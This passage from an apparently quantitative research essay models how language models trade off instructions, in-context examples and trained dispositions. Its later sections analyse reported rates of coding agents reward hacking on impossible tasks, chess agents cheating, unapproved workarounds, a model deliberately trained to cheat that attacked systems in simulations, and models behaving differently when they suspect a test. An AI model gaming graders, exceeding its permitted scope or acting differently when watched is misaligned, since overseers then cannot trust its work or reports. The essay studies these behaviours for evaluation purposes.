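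Internal changes of this kind could test selective influence more strictly than prompt changes, which may affect habit and control together. An experimenter could strengthen a suspected control component, then repeat the congruent, incongruent and neutral trials and a run with no instruction. If the component affects only control, compliance should rise on the incongruent trials while the answers without an instruction stay the same. If those answers change as well, the component also affects the habit.

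## Instructions set against repeated examples in the conversation

The earlier answers in a conversation can affect a language model's next answer as strongly as an instruction does. They are a third influence, distinct from trained dispositions because they are in the prompt, and from instructions because they don't specify what the model should do. The equations for C and A have no term for this influence.

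Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested how models respond when an instruction conflicts with repeated examples in the conversation. In one version of their experiment, the user asks for "USA" as the answer to every question, then asks an ordinary question, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The researchers scripted the assistant's reply as "EU". After 1 to 50 of these scripted replies, the model answers a new question on its own. The researchers tested 13 models at 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each length.

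When the instruction asked for a fixed answer like "USA", average compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Four models complied at most half the time after a single scripted reply, while Llama 3.3 still complied 95% of the time after 50 such replies. Scores on a test of graduate-level science and a test of instruction following did not significantly predict which models would comply.

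Compliance rose somewhat during post-training. OLMo 3.1 32B complied 4% of the time after training on example answers and 11% after further training on preferences between answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise the rate further.

### Fixed and varied answers

In eight other conditions the answers varied. In one, the instruction was to translate each question into Russian, but the scripted replies were in French. Average compliance with the instruction was 43%, compared with 27% when the answers were fixed. The models might have resisted the examples better because they had to pay attention to the question, or because the examples were all different. To find out which, Camassa and Shiller gave three of the models tasks with only one of these features.

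| Task | Depends on the question | Answers vary | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "USA" | No | No | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Label the question "science" or "humanities" | Yes | Hardly | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write facts about a set topic | No | Yes | 41% | 87% | 62% |
| Original varied tasks | Yes | Yes | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The researchers conclude that variety is the main source of resistance. The results for Gemma and GPT-5.2 support this, but Llama complied less when the answers varied. They also describe Llama as close to the ceiling on both new tasks, which does not fit its 62% on the facts task.

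Variety in the examples could matter because a model can copy a repeated answer without working out what task the examples illustrate. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) separates copying from inferring the task by using examples that all have the same answer, followed by a question with a different one. In a letter-counting task, OLMo3-7B scored near 0% throughout pretraining, while the larger OLMo3-32B gave the right answer more often. Examples may therefore influence a model in two ways, through copying and through inferring a task. Both favour "EU" after repeated "EU" replies, but a series of different French sentences offers no single answer to copy.

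### The effect of reasoning

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without written reasoning, and both complied more often when they used it. For fixed answers, compliance rose from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B and from 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures) to 64% for GPT-5.2. For varied answers, it rose from 4% to 60% for Hermes and from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2.

The reasoning also shows that failures can have different causes. In one conversation, Hermes was instructed to translate into Russian but shown 43 scripted replies in French. It reasoned that the user had probably meant French, and answered in French. In another, it reasoned that the answer should be "USA" and then wrote "EU". Both would count as failures of control under the equations, but in the first case the examples changed how the model interpreted the instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive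 Instruction Following* (2026) studies this kind of reinterpretation by placing a single sentence after the instruction.

### Instructions that agree with training

Two pairs of fixed-answer conditions tested whether compliance depends on what the instruction asks for. In one pair, the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" while the scripted replies were "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. The other pair used "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Across the 13 models, compliance averaged 12 percentage points higher when the instruction agreed with the model's training. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap, complying 87% of the time when the instruction agreed with its training and 6% when it did not.

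These look like an inclusion and an exclusion condition. The response that training favours is the value-affirming or true statement, which Opus made in 87% of trials when the instruction asked for it. When the instruction asked for the opposite, Opus complied in only 6% of trials, so it made the favoured statement in the other 94%. Camassa and Shiller did not use the process dissociation equations, which give

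C = 0.87 − 0.94 = −0.07

A = 0.94/(1 + 0.07) = 0.88

The negative C here comes from the design of the test, whereas the smallest Qwen3.5 model's negative C was probably due to unstable answers. When the instruction changed from "love" to "hate", the scripted replies changed from "hate" to "love", so the subtraction gives the effect of the instruction minus the effect of the examples. A value near zero means the two effects were about equal, though both could have been large.

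The figure of 0.94 also depends on the assumption that Opus copied the examples whenever it did not comply. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so a refusal or an ordinary answer to the question would also have counted as non-compliance. If more than 7% of the replies were of this kind, C would be positive.

The table also includes the models with the highest and lowest compliance. Their figures are approximate because they come from the average over all fixed-answer conditions. However, compliance hardly differed between instructions that agreed with training and those that opposed it.

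| Model | Favoured statement when the instruction asks for it | Favoured statement when the instruction asks for the opposite | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.94 | −0.07 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.50 |

Qwen's C is −0.98 because it repeats the examples, which conflict with the instruction. Taken literally, that score would mean that Qwen almost always does the opposite of what the prompt asks, but if the examples agreed with the instruction, it would presumably appear to follow the instruction perfectly.

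Llama and Qwen may each have a trained preference even though A is 0.50 for both. If a model complies equally often with both instructions, its two rates add up to 1 and A is always 0.50, as it was for an obedient model in the sentiment test. The instruction may override Llama's preference, and the examples may override Qwen's.

### How examples and training combine

The two results for Opus contain information about its training, because training is the only influence that favours the same statement in both. Extracting this information requires an assumption about how the three influences combine. They may add in log odds, as the colour and word signals do in the single-mechanism account of the Stroop task.

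Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide some support for this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers that fitted an undesirable personality, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. Without any direct changes to the model's activations, which they also studied, their formula is

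log odds of a fitting answer = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's tendency before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ and α are constants estimated from the data. Each further example adds less than the one before. The full formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with results not used to fit it.

The formula also lets us measure a disposition by the number of examples needed to overcome it. With invented values of γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a model with b = −3 reaches even odds after 9 examples, and a model with b = −6 reaches them after 36.

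For Opus, the log odds of the favoured statement are 1.90 when the instruction asks for it and 2.75 when the instruction asks for the opposite. If the influences add, averaging the two values cancels the effects of the instruction and examples, leaving 2.33 for training, or odds of about 10 to 1. Half the difference between the two values, −0.43, is the strength of the instruction minus the strength of the examples.

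These numbers are only rough, because the published rates combine conversations with 1 to 50 examples. By these numbers, Opus should say "USA" about 40% of the time in the version with "USA" and "EU" if training favours neither, but the published averages imply about 60%. Combining different lengths could explain the difference, but so could a trained preference for "USA". Camassa and Shiller never tested an instruction to say "EU" against examples of "USA", which would have revealed such a preference.

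### A crossed design

Separating the effects of training, the instruction and the examples requires varying the instruction and the examples independently. Each can favour the statement that training favours, favour its opposite, or be neutral, which makes nine combinations. The table shows how often two invented models produce the statement that training favours. Training has a strength of 2.33 in both models. The instruction and examples have strengths of 0.5 and 0.93 in the first model, and 4 and 4.43 in the second.

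| Instruction | Examples | Weak prompt effects | Strong prompt effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Opposite | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Opposite | Favoured | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Favoured | Favoured | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Opposite | Opposite | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Favoured | None | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Opposite | None | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Neutral | Favoured | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | Opposite | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Neutral | None | 0.91 | 0.91 |

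The top two rows show the combinations Camassa and Shiller tested, and both invented models match the results for Opus in those rows. The rows with an instruction and no examples are ordinary inclusion and exclusion conditions, and they give a C of 0.08 for the first model and 0.84 for the second. The published figures are therefore compatible with either almost no control or a great deal of it.

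The rows where instruction and examples agree help show whether the two effects add. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, found that an instruction and a history of earlier actions can each have little effect alone but a strong effect together. If the effects add in log odds, changing the instruction should shift the log odds by the same amount whatever the examples are. An experimenter could check this most easily by measuring the probability of each statement directly, as Wang did with redefined words.

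Neutral prompts would have to ask for one of the two statements without favouring either, and list them in both orders. Leaving the instruction out wouldn't work, because a model asked only for the capital of France will answer "Paris", not "I love being helpful".

Earlier studies contain parts of this design. *IHEval* (2025) tested whether models followed formatting rules in a system message. Their scores fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the earlier conversation conflicted with the rules. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels on examples to set them against training, with no contrary instruction. Large models adopted the reversed labels, but small ones did not, and GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that examples alone still cannot make small models reverse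 a label's usual meaning.

Evidence from models' internals also supports treating instructions and examples as separate influences. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that the attention heads most useful for inferring a task from instructions play only a minor role in inferring it from examples.

### Dispositions or characters

A more fundamental objection is that a language model has no dispositions of its own to measure. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model produces text for whatever range of characters fits the conversation so far, and narrows that range as the conversation continues. They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the model never settles on an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that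 fits all its earlier replies. They conclude that there is no true voice behind the characters and that it is "role-play all the way down". On this view, 50 scripted replies of "I hate being helpful" indicate a different character rather than overcome a disposition.

Shanahan and his co-authors mainly discussed models that had only been pretrained. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training makes some versions of the Assistant character more likely than others, and the conversation then shifts those probabilities. They use this to explain why a long series of examples in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests can make a model agree to the next one. This account also allows for a trained disposition, which is the set of probabilities before the conversation begins. The term b in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues represents roughly the same thing.

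The gap for Opus is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Both kinds of conversation contained the same two statements with their roles swapped, so if only the conversation mattered, Opus should have complied about equally often in both. Instead, the rates differed by 81 percentage points. Gemma-3 27B had no gap with the same kinds of conversation, so the difference between the two models must come from the models themselves. However, Gemma followed the examples so consistently that any preference would have been hard to detect.

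The gap is weaker evidence of a trained value because Opus's figures combine a pair of statements about helpfulness with a pair about the shape of the Earth, which tests knowledge. "I hate being helpful" may also just be an unlikely sentence for a chatbot to produce.

Other results support the objection. When models had to work a liking or dislike of being helpful into varied answers, for instance about cats and dogs, Opus's compliance differed by only 1 point between the two instructions, though the gap would also be small if Opus had followed both nearly always or hardly ever. Kimi K2's compliance was 51 points higher when it had to express dislike. Asking models to predict their next answer also changed how often some of them complied. With fixed answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%.

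If scripted replies work by indicating a character, they should lose their effect once the model is told that someone else wrote them. Camassa and Shiller tested this in the "USA" task by giving six models such a warning. Compliance rose in five, most in Gemma-3 12B (from 14% to 54%), and fell in Llama 3.3 from 100% to 52%. Gemma's remaining failures suggest that examples also work in other ways, such as copying. But the warning also repeated the instruction and named the unwanted answer, so the experiment can't show which part of the warning had an effect.

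Changing the task can shift a model's preferences even when the prompt assigns no character. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries or outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such setting. In the country comparisons, the choices differed significantly between settings in 37% of 300 tests, and in more than half of the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models compared outcomes of different kinds, the broad order stayed the same, but the amount of one outcome a model would trade for another changed by a median factor of about 2.5.

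All five models ranked richer countries of the Global North higher when the questions gave no setting than they did on average across the other settings. A run without an instruction, the usual check on A, therefore measures a tendency in only one context. Repeating the crossed design in several settings would show how much the estimate for training depends on that context.

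## Coding agents told not to cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the person who set it wanted. A coding agent does this when its program passes the available tests but doesn't solve the problem. Training can accidentally reward this behaviour. If a developer then forbids it in the prompt, the instruction conflicts with the trained tendency.

### Impossible tasks

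Anthropic tests its Claude models on programming problems that have no valid solution. The agent keeps trying until it gives up, which is the right result, or cheats, which a classifier identifies. The tests use one prompt with minimal instructions and another that also asks for a general solution, forbids a common shortcut and tells the model to say so if the problem is unreasonable.

The first four rows of the table come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. Anthropic repeated the experiment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates in the last two rows come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that card.

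| Model | Card | No prohibition | Prohibition | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | 54% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 55% | 35% | 36% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 53% | 20% | 62% |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |

Every model cheated less when told not to, but none stopped. The cheating rate of Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later in April 2026, fell from 45.0% to 12.5%, a larger relative drop than that of any model in the table.

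The two cards give different rates for Opus 4.6 with the prohibition, 23% in the first and 37.5% in the second. Allowing for rounding, every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 tasks. If so, Opus 4.6 cheated on 9 tasks in the first card and 15 in the second. That difference could be due to chance, and the test may also have changed. Anthropic states that Mythos Preview cheated less than all its earlier models in both conditions, but the earlier card gives Haiku 4.5 a lower rate than Mythos Preview's without the prohibition.

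### The missing inclusion rate

It is tempting to use the rate without a prohibition as the inclusion rate. For Mythos Preview, that would give

C = 0.375 − 0.200 = 0.175

A = 0.200/(1 − 0.175) = 0.24

But the prompt didn't tell the model to cheat, so the rate equals A, not C + A(1 − C). If the equations apply, A is 0.375 for Mythos Preview, and the calculation above understates its disposition by about a third.

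The exclusion rate is still A(1 − C), so the two published rates are enough to estimate control in a different way:

C = 1 − (rate with prohibition / rate with no instruction)

This is the relative fall in the table, 0.47 for Mythos Preview. The mistaken method gives the absolute fall, A × C, which mixes the two influences. A fall of 10 percentage points could mean that a prohibition stopped all cheating by a model that cheated on 10% of tasks (C = 1), or that it had little effect on a model that cheated on 60% (C = 0.17).

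Running an inclusion condition would still be a useful check. With A at 0.375 and C at 0.47, the equations predict that Mythos Preview would cheat on 67% of tasks if the prompt asked it to. If the actual figure were 90%, the standard formulas would give C = 0.70 and A = 0.67, which conflicts with the 37.5% measured without an instruction. At least one assumption would then be false. For example, the model might obey a request to cheat more reliably than it obeys a prohibition.

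Pooling the tasks also affects the estimate of C. Suppose that on half the tasks a model cheats 70% of the time without an instruction and the prohibition works 20% of the time, while on the other half it cheats 5% of the time and the prohibition works 90% of the time. The prohibition lowers the pooled cheating rate from 37.5% to 28.25%, so C is about 0.25, although the average across tasks is 0.55. This relative fall gives more weight to the tasks on which the model cheats most, so it is a good measure of how much cheating the prohibition prevents but a poor one of how often the model would obey it on a typical task.

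### Prompts that encourage cheating

In a similar Anthropic test, models operate a computer through its graphical interface. The task is impossible as the user described it, and the right response is to go back to the user. Anthropic ran the test with system prompts that either encourage or discourage unapproved workarounds, and with a neutral prompt. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview's rate of these workarounds fell from 13.3% with the neutral prompt to 3.8% with a discouraging one, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

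For Opus 4.6, the relative fall is C = −0.32, which means the rate rose, in this case by 7.6 points. If the rise is real, it could come from a misreading or from the rebound some models show after a negated word. But the four percentages are consistent with 75 to 80 runs per condition, and with so few runs a rise of this size could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the rate did not fall, because Anthropic had already found in an earlier version of the test that Opus 4.6, unlike previous models, continued its unapproved workarounds when the system prompt actively discouraged them.

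An encouraging prompt can be used to measure the inclusion rate only if the judge counts every use of a workaround in every condition, whether or not the prompt permits it. Once the prompt permits a workaround, a model that uses one is obeying rather than cheating, so a judge looking for misconduct might stop counting it.

An older chess test, from 2025, provides all three rates. Researchers asked models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them, in a setting where they could cheat. The researchers added "Please win at all costs", "Please don't cheat" or nothing to the prompt. The Claude models of the time cheated only when urged to win at all costs, and rarely even then, but two OpenAI models often cheated. The table shows how often the models tried to cheat. It also includes estimates from the standard equations, but the researchers did not calculate these estimates themselves.

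| Model | "Win at all costs" | Nothing added | "Don't cheat" | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 72% | 12% | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| o1-preview | 41% | 16% | 0% | 0.41 | 0.00 |

If the assumptions held, A would match the cheating rate with no added instruction, but it is much too low for both models. The two instructions probably differ in strength, since the opposite of "Don't cheat" is "Cheat", and a prompt to win at all costs only hints at that. If o3's A is taken as 0.72, the encouragement determined the outcome on 14% of the occasions when it could have, and the prohibition on 83%. These percentages are separate estimates of C for the two conditions, and the gap between them shows how badly an unmatched pair of prompts can violate invariance.

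The result also depends on what counts as cheating. The researchers separately recorded games in which a model planned or hinted at cheating but did not try it. Counting these as cheating raises o3's rates to 98%, 82% and 36%, in the same order as the table. C hardly changes, at 0.62, but A rises from 0.33 to 0.95. The choice of what to count also matters for current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that a classifier flagged attempts to cheat in at least 20% of training episodes in one set of environments. In a large family of coding environments, the model cheated and was rewarded for it in only about 0.06% of episodes.

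### What the task already asks for

The chess result for o3 has another possible explanation. The original prompt already told the model to win against a powerful engine, which was impossible by fair means, so adding "at all costs" may have changed little. In that case, the 72% is partly an inclusion rate.

The same could be true of the impossible programming problems. Anthropic describes many of them as extremely under-specified, and gives this as the reason for adding such an explicit prohibition. An agent that takes a request to pass a set of tests literally may cheat because it is following the request as written. Suppose this happens on 20% of tasks and that a disposition to cheat can operate on the rest. For Mythos Preview,

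0.375 = 0.20 + A(1 − 0.20)

which gives A = 0.22. The value of 20% is invented, and the published rates cannot show what it really is. An unprompted rate therefore measures a trained disposition only when the task itself is neutral about how to succeed, whereas a coding task nearly always sets a goal.

The prohibition may also reduce cheating partly by clarifying the task, because it makes clear that an honest report of failure is acceptable. The minimal prompt leaves this open. An agent that cheats only because it sees no permitted way to stop would then stop cheating under the prohibition, and the drop in cheating would look like control over a disposition to cheat.

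Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested both remedies in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings, five of them not involving coding, in which a model can score highly through unintended behaviour. Giving the model an explicit way to abandon a task reduced the behaviour substantially but did not end it. Telling the model not to exploit particular features of the setting did not end it either. So some unprompted cheating depends on whether the model has an honest way out. An experimenter could separate the two effects by running the impossible tasks with a way out alone, a prohibition alone, both, and neither.

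Two of their settings change the situation rather than give instructions about cheating. In one, a model works as a customer service agent and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for hostile customers than for satisfied ones. Other reasons for omitting the link, such as forgetting, should affect both groups and cancel out. However, they count any negative difference as zero, which makes small random differences look like gaming. If a model omitted the link 10% of the time for both groups, with 50 conversations in each, the measure would still average about 2%.

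Some tasks include a prohibition from the start. After real incidents in which its models went out of bounds during security tests, Anthropic added a pre-release test with no permitted solution. The test is a capture-the-flag exercise with a defined scope, in which an agent searches computer systems for a hidden piece of text. An agent that violates the scope has failed under an exclusion instruction, so the violation rate cannot be compared directly with the unprompted rates on impossible programming problems. Anthropic reports a milder incident, from external testing of Fable 5.1, to illustrate what happens without proper instructions about a task's boundaries.

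### Models with a known history

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models, where the later version had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later version gamed the tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the reinforcement learning had used coding problems, which suggests that the behaviour came from training on similar tasks.

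Some of the increase in cheating may come from greater ability. The earlier versions struggled in the more complicated settings, and a model that cannot get far enough to cheat will have a low cheating rate whatever its inclination. Testing both versions with an instruction not to cheat would make the comparison more informative. If training had changed only the disposition to cheat, the rate without the instruction would rise, but the instruction would reduce cheating by the same proportion in both versions.

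Anthropic attributes one kind of unauthorised action by Mythos 5.1 to a more specific source, some computer-use training tasks that accidentally rewarded it. Around half of all the computer-use training environments turned out to encourage reward hacking or leave room for it. In a new test, Mythos 5.1 attempted the unauthorised action in 100% of runs, but so did every other Claude model tested. Their training may have contained the same flaw, or the action may have had another cause, and only a version trained without the faulty tasks could settle this.

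One advantage of a 100% rate is that it equals the inclusion rate, since encouragement could not raise it. A single run with a prohibition would then be enough to calculate C.

In 2026 Anthropic also deliberately trained a model to cheat, by giving a large Claude model extensive reinforcement learning in 80 environments that researchers knew were open to reward hacking. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and later attacked computer systems without authorisation in simulations, which the version from before this training never did. The two versions are the closest equivalent in language models to the habits of known strength that psychologists created in people, although the researchers could not set the strength to a chosen value such as 75%.

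The missing inclusion rate matters less when the disposition is this strong. Suppose a model cheats on 95% of tasks with no instruction and 20% with a prohibition. An encouraging prompt should not lower the rate, so the inclusion rate must lie between 0.95 and 1, which gives an A between 0.80 and 1.00 under the standard formulas. For Mythos Preview, the inclusion rate could be anywhere from 0.375 to 1, so A could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.00. An experimenter could test the equations on a model like Hacker-Opus by checking whether A estimated from matched encouraging and discouraging prompts agrees with the unprompted rate.

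That check would have to use tasks with a clear grader and an opportunity to earn reward through bad behaviour. Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests that lacked one or the other. It therefore seems disposed to cheat when a task has a score to win, so A would be high on graded tasks and low on others.

Control is also harder to interpret in such a model, because its written reasoning in the simulations focused on satisfying the grader. If the prompt prohibits cheating, the model may comply because it infers that the grader will penalise cheating. C would then be high in the test, yet the model might ignore the same prohibition if it had evidence that the grader rewarded cheating anyway.

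Changing the instructions can't easily show whether a model is following a prohibition or its beliefs about the grader, because a new instruction may change both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead train versions of a model to hold contrasting beliefs about the grader. If these versions behave differently under the same prohibition, the prohibition is not the only thing determining their behaviour.

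### Suspicion of a test

A model may also behave well because it suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion in Mythos Preview's internals and found them in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. In its later card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports significant rates of such awareness and of reasoning about grading, and says that neither is always visible in what the model writes.

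Suspicion can hide part of the disposition even if it is equally common in every condition, and it also distorts C if it is more common in one condition than another. The prohibition in the impossible-task test could well increase suspicion because it mentions that the task may be infeasible and the tests may be wrong, which a user with an ordinary programming problem has little reason to write.

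Suppose a model cheats on 40% of tasks when it takes them to be real and 10% when it suspects a test. It suspects a test on 20% of tasks with no prohibition and on 80% with one. The prohibition has no other effect. The cheating rates are then

no prohibition = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.34

prohibition = 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.16

The relative fall gives C = 0.53, slightly above the value for Mythos Preview. If the model recognised that the work was real, it would cheat on 40% of such tasks with or without the prohibition.

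No published figures show whether suspicion differs between the two conditions of the impossible-task test, but it does vary with the kind of task. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted episodes in which the model wrote about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. This happened in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and in around 5% of episodes in alignment-related environments at the end of training. The difference shows that one model's awareness of its circumstances can change greatly between settings, although reasoning about a grader is not the same as suspecting a safety test.

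The simplest check would be to count mentions of testing under each prompt, but refusals can inflate the count. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about evaluation than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's behavioural tests, which Anthropic attributes mostly to more frequent refusals and the way the model phrases them. Telling a model not to cheat could similarly raise the count by leading it to report more tasks as impossible, even if it is no more suspicious of being tested. Comparing only the runs in which the model seems unsuspecting would not solve the problem, because the most obviously broken tasks may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the most tempting to cheat on.

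A more direct test would change the suspicion itself. Anthropic ran some of its behavioural tests on a version of Mythos Preview in which it had suppressed the internal signs of test awareness. An experimenter could give that version the impossible tasks with and without the prohibition. If the relative fall in cheating stayed near 47%, suspicion would be an unlikely explanation. A smaller fall would be harder to interpret, because the suppression might also have weakened the model's ability to follow the prohibition. To check this, the experimenter would need to test whether the same version still follows an unrelated instruction.
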